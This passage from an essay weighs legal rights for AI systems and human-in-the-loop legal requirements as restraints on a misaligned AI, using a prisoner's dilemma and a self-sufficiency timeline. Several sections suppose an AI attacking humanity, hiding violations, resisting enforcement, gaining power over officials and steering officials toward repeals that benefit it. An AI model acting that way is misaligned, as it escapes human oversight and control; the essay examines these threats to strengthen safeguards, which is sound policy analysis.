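They describe the present situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off at peace. In an example with invented numbers, humans and an AI system each get 3 if they leave each other alone and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The AI system does better by attacking whether humans are peaceful (5 instead of 3) or hostile (1 instead of 0). Humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1 each.

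Trade can change the choice by making peace more valuable. Suppose trade raises what each side gets from peace from 3 to 6. The AI system would then do worse by attacking a peaceful humanity, because it would still get only 5 from an attack. But trade requires some confidence that the other side will keep its promises. Under present law, people could take whatever an AI system had earned, and it could not go to court. Salib and Goldstein propose private-law rights so that the two sides can make many small deals and come to value future ones. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, they point out that companies and nation-states already have such rights, and argue that the rights make conflict less likely in those cases too.

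Even in the example, peace is not guaranteed. An AI system that expects an attack still does better by attacking, because its payoff is 1 instead of 0. Rights help only if each side believes the other will respect them.

A more serious difficulty is that the payoffs may change. An AI system that depends on people for chips and repairs has a lot to lose from a war. If it no longer needs them and expects to win easily, an attack might be worth 20 to it instead of 5, and it would no longer prefer trade worth 6. Karnofsky raises this kind of doubt when discussing whether AI systems might deserve rights. He would welcome a compromise, but he expects that AI systems able to defeat humanity outright would run the world according to their own goals.

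Salib and Goldstein want to let AI systems own assets, but Kulveit and colleagues want to restrict such ownership, which is another reason for caution. An AI system with property rights could lawfully accumulate wealth and use it to influence politics, even if it never attacked anyone. It would also no longer need a human proxy to hold a building, so there would be one fewer person who might report it.

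The proposal is probably strongest for AI systems that are neither hostile nor overwhelmingly powerful, and that might cooperate if it were safe to do so. Existing reforms would not test the proposal. Under Delaware's bill, the company's property would ultimately benefit whoever owns the company, and the AI manager would have no assets of its own to protect.

### Before and after self-sufficiency

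A lawful AI business might need human institutions long after it stopped needing human workers, and legal recognition could be the last thing it needed from people. Its robots could maintain the building and its software could negotiate with customers, but it would still need a court to make those customers pay.

A misaligned AI would need institutional recognition mainly to get chips and electricity. Once it could produce both without human labour, failing a bank's identity check would barely hinder it.

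Suppose AI systems become self-sufficient in year S, and the last legal requirement for a human disappears in year L. The lawful business depends on people until the later of the two dates, but legal steps restrain the misaligned AI only until the earlier one, at best. If S is 12 and L is 20, the lawful business depends on people for 20 years, while legal steps restrain the misaligned AI for no more than 12. If a sweeping law brings L forward to year 3, only physical dependence restrains the AI for the next nine years.

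On this argument, abruptly changing the law does the most harm while AI systems still need human labour, and keeping the requirements after year 12 adds little protection against a misaligned AI. The requirements could also stop restraining an AI system before either date if it found reliable proxies.

Self-sufficiency is not quite enough for an AI system to ignore the law, though. A robot-run factory might need no human workers and still be unable to keep the police out. If it had no title to its land, it could operate only until somebody enforced a court order against it. To ignore title and permits safely, a misaligned AI would also have to resist enforcement or hide its violations.

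An AI system might gain that ability before it became self-sufficient, which Cotra thinks is plausible. Legal steps might then even help it. Engineers who would refuse to connect an illegal data centre might connect one with a valid permit, which an AI system with power over the officials could get.

### Enforcement and the decision to repeal

The most important objection is that people may go on enforcing the law, through police forces and armies, after AI systems become self-sufficient. Legal steps could help them act together, because a missing permit or a false owner gives officials a reason to investigate and a judge a reason to authorise a search. A misaligned AI might therefore be exposed by failing to meet a requirement, even if it could operate without meeting it.

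This objection is strong as long as people control the means of enforcement. Kulveit and colleagues point out that human police and soldiers can refuse orders, and that governments have reasons to replace some of them with AI. If AI systems made the arrests and operated the weapons, courts could enforce their orders only if those systems obeyed, even if the law were unchanged and every judge were human.

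Others may object that repeal is a human decision. If voters or their representatives let a company run without a human manager, they have used their control over AI, and they can change their minds. Many steps that require a human also waste time, and it would be odd to keep them all in case one stopped a misaligned AI.

This is largely true. People made every removal in the table for their own reasons, such as a pandemic or the cost of filing fees, and none of the removals shows an AI system bringing about a change of law. But decisions can have effects that the people making them didn't foresee. The Treasury's exemption made it easier for everyone to hide ownership of a company, including any AI system that might one day try to acquire one.

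Changing their minds could also be difficult if the people who used to do the work, such as Utah's doctors, had become scarce.

AI systems might also influence the decision. The AI Futures Project expects AI companies with superintelligent systems to use them to persuade bureaucracies to cut red tape. It cites a survey in which 51% of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. Most of those employees were presumably using it to draft emails, not to decide policy. But if officials came to rely on AI to understand a rule, they might repeal it on the advice of a system that would benefit from the repeal.

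A legislature that wanted to keep the decision with humans could make the few most important steps slower to repeal. It could put them in separate laws, give different bodies the power to waive them, and make emergency waivers expire, as New York's did. Lawful businesses would face longer waits and higher fees, and some would look for ways around the rules.
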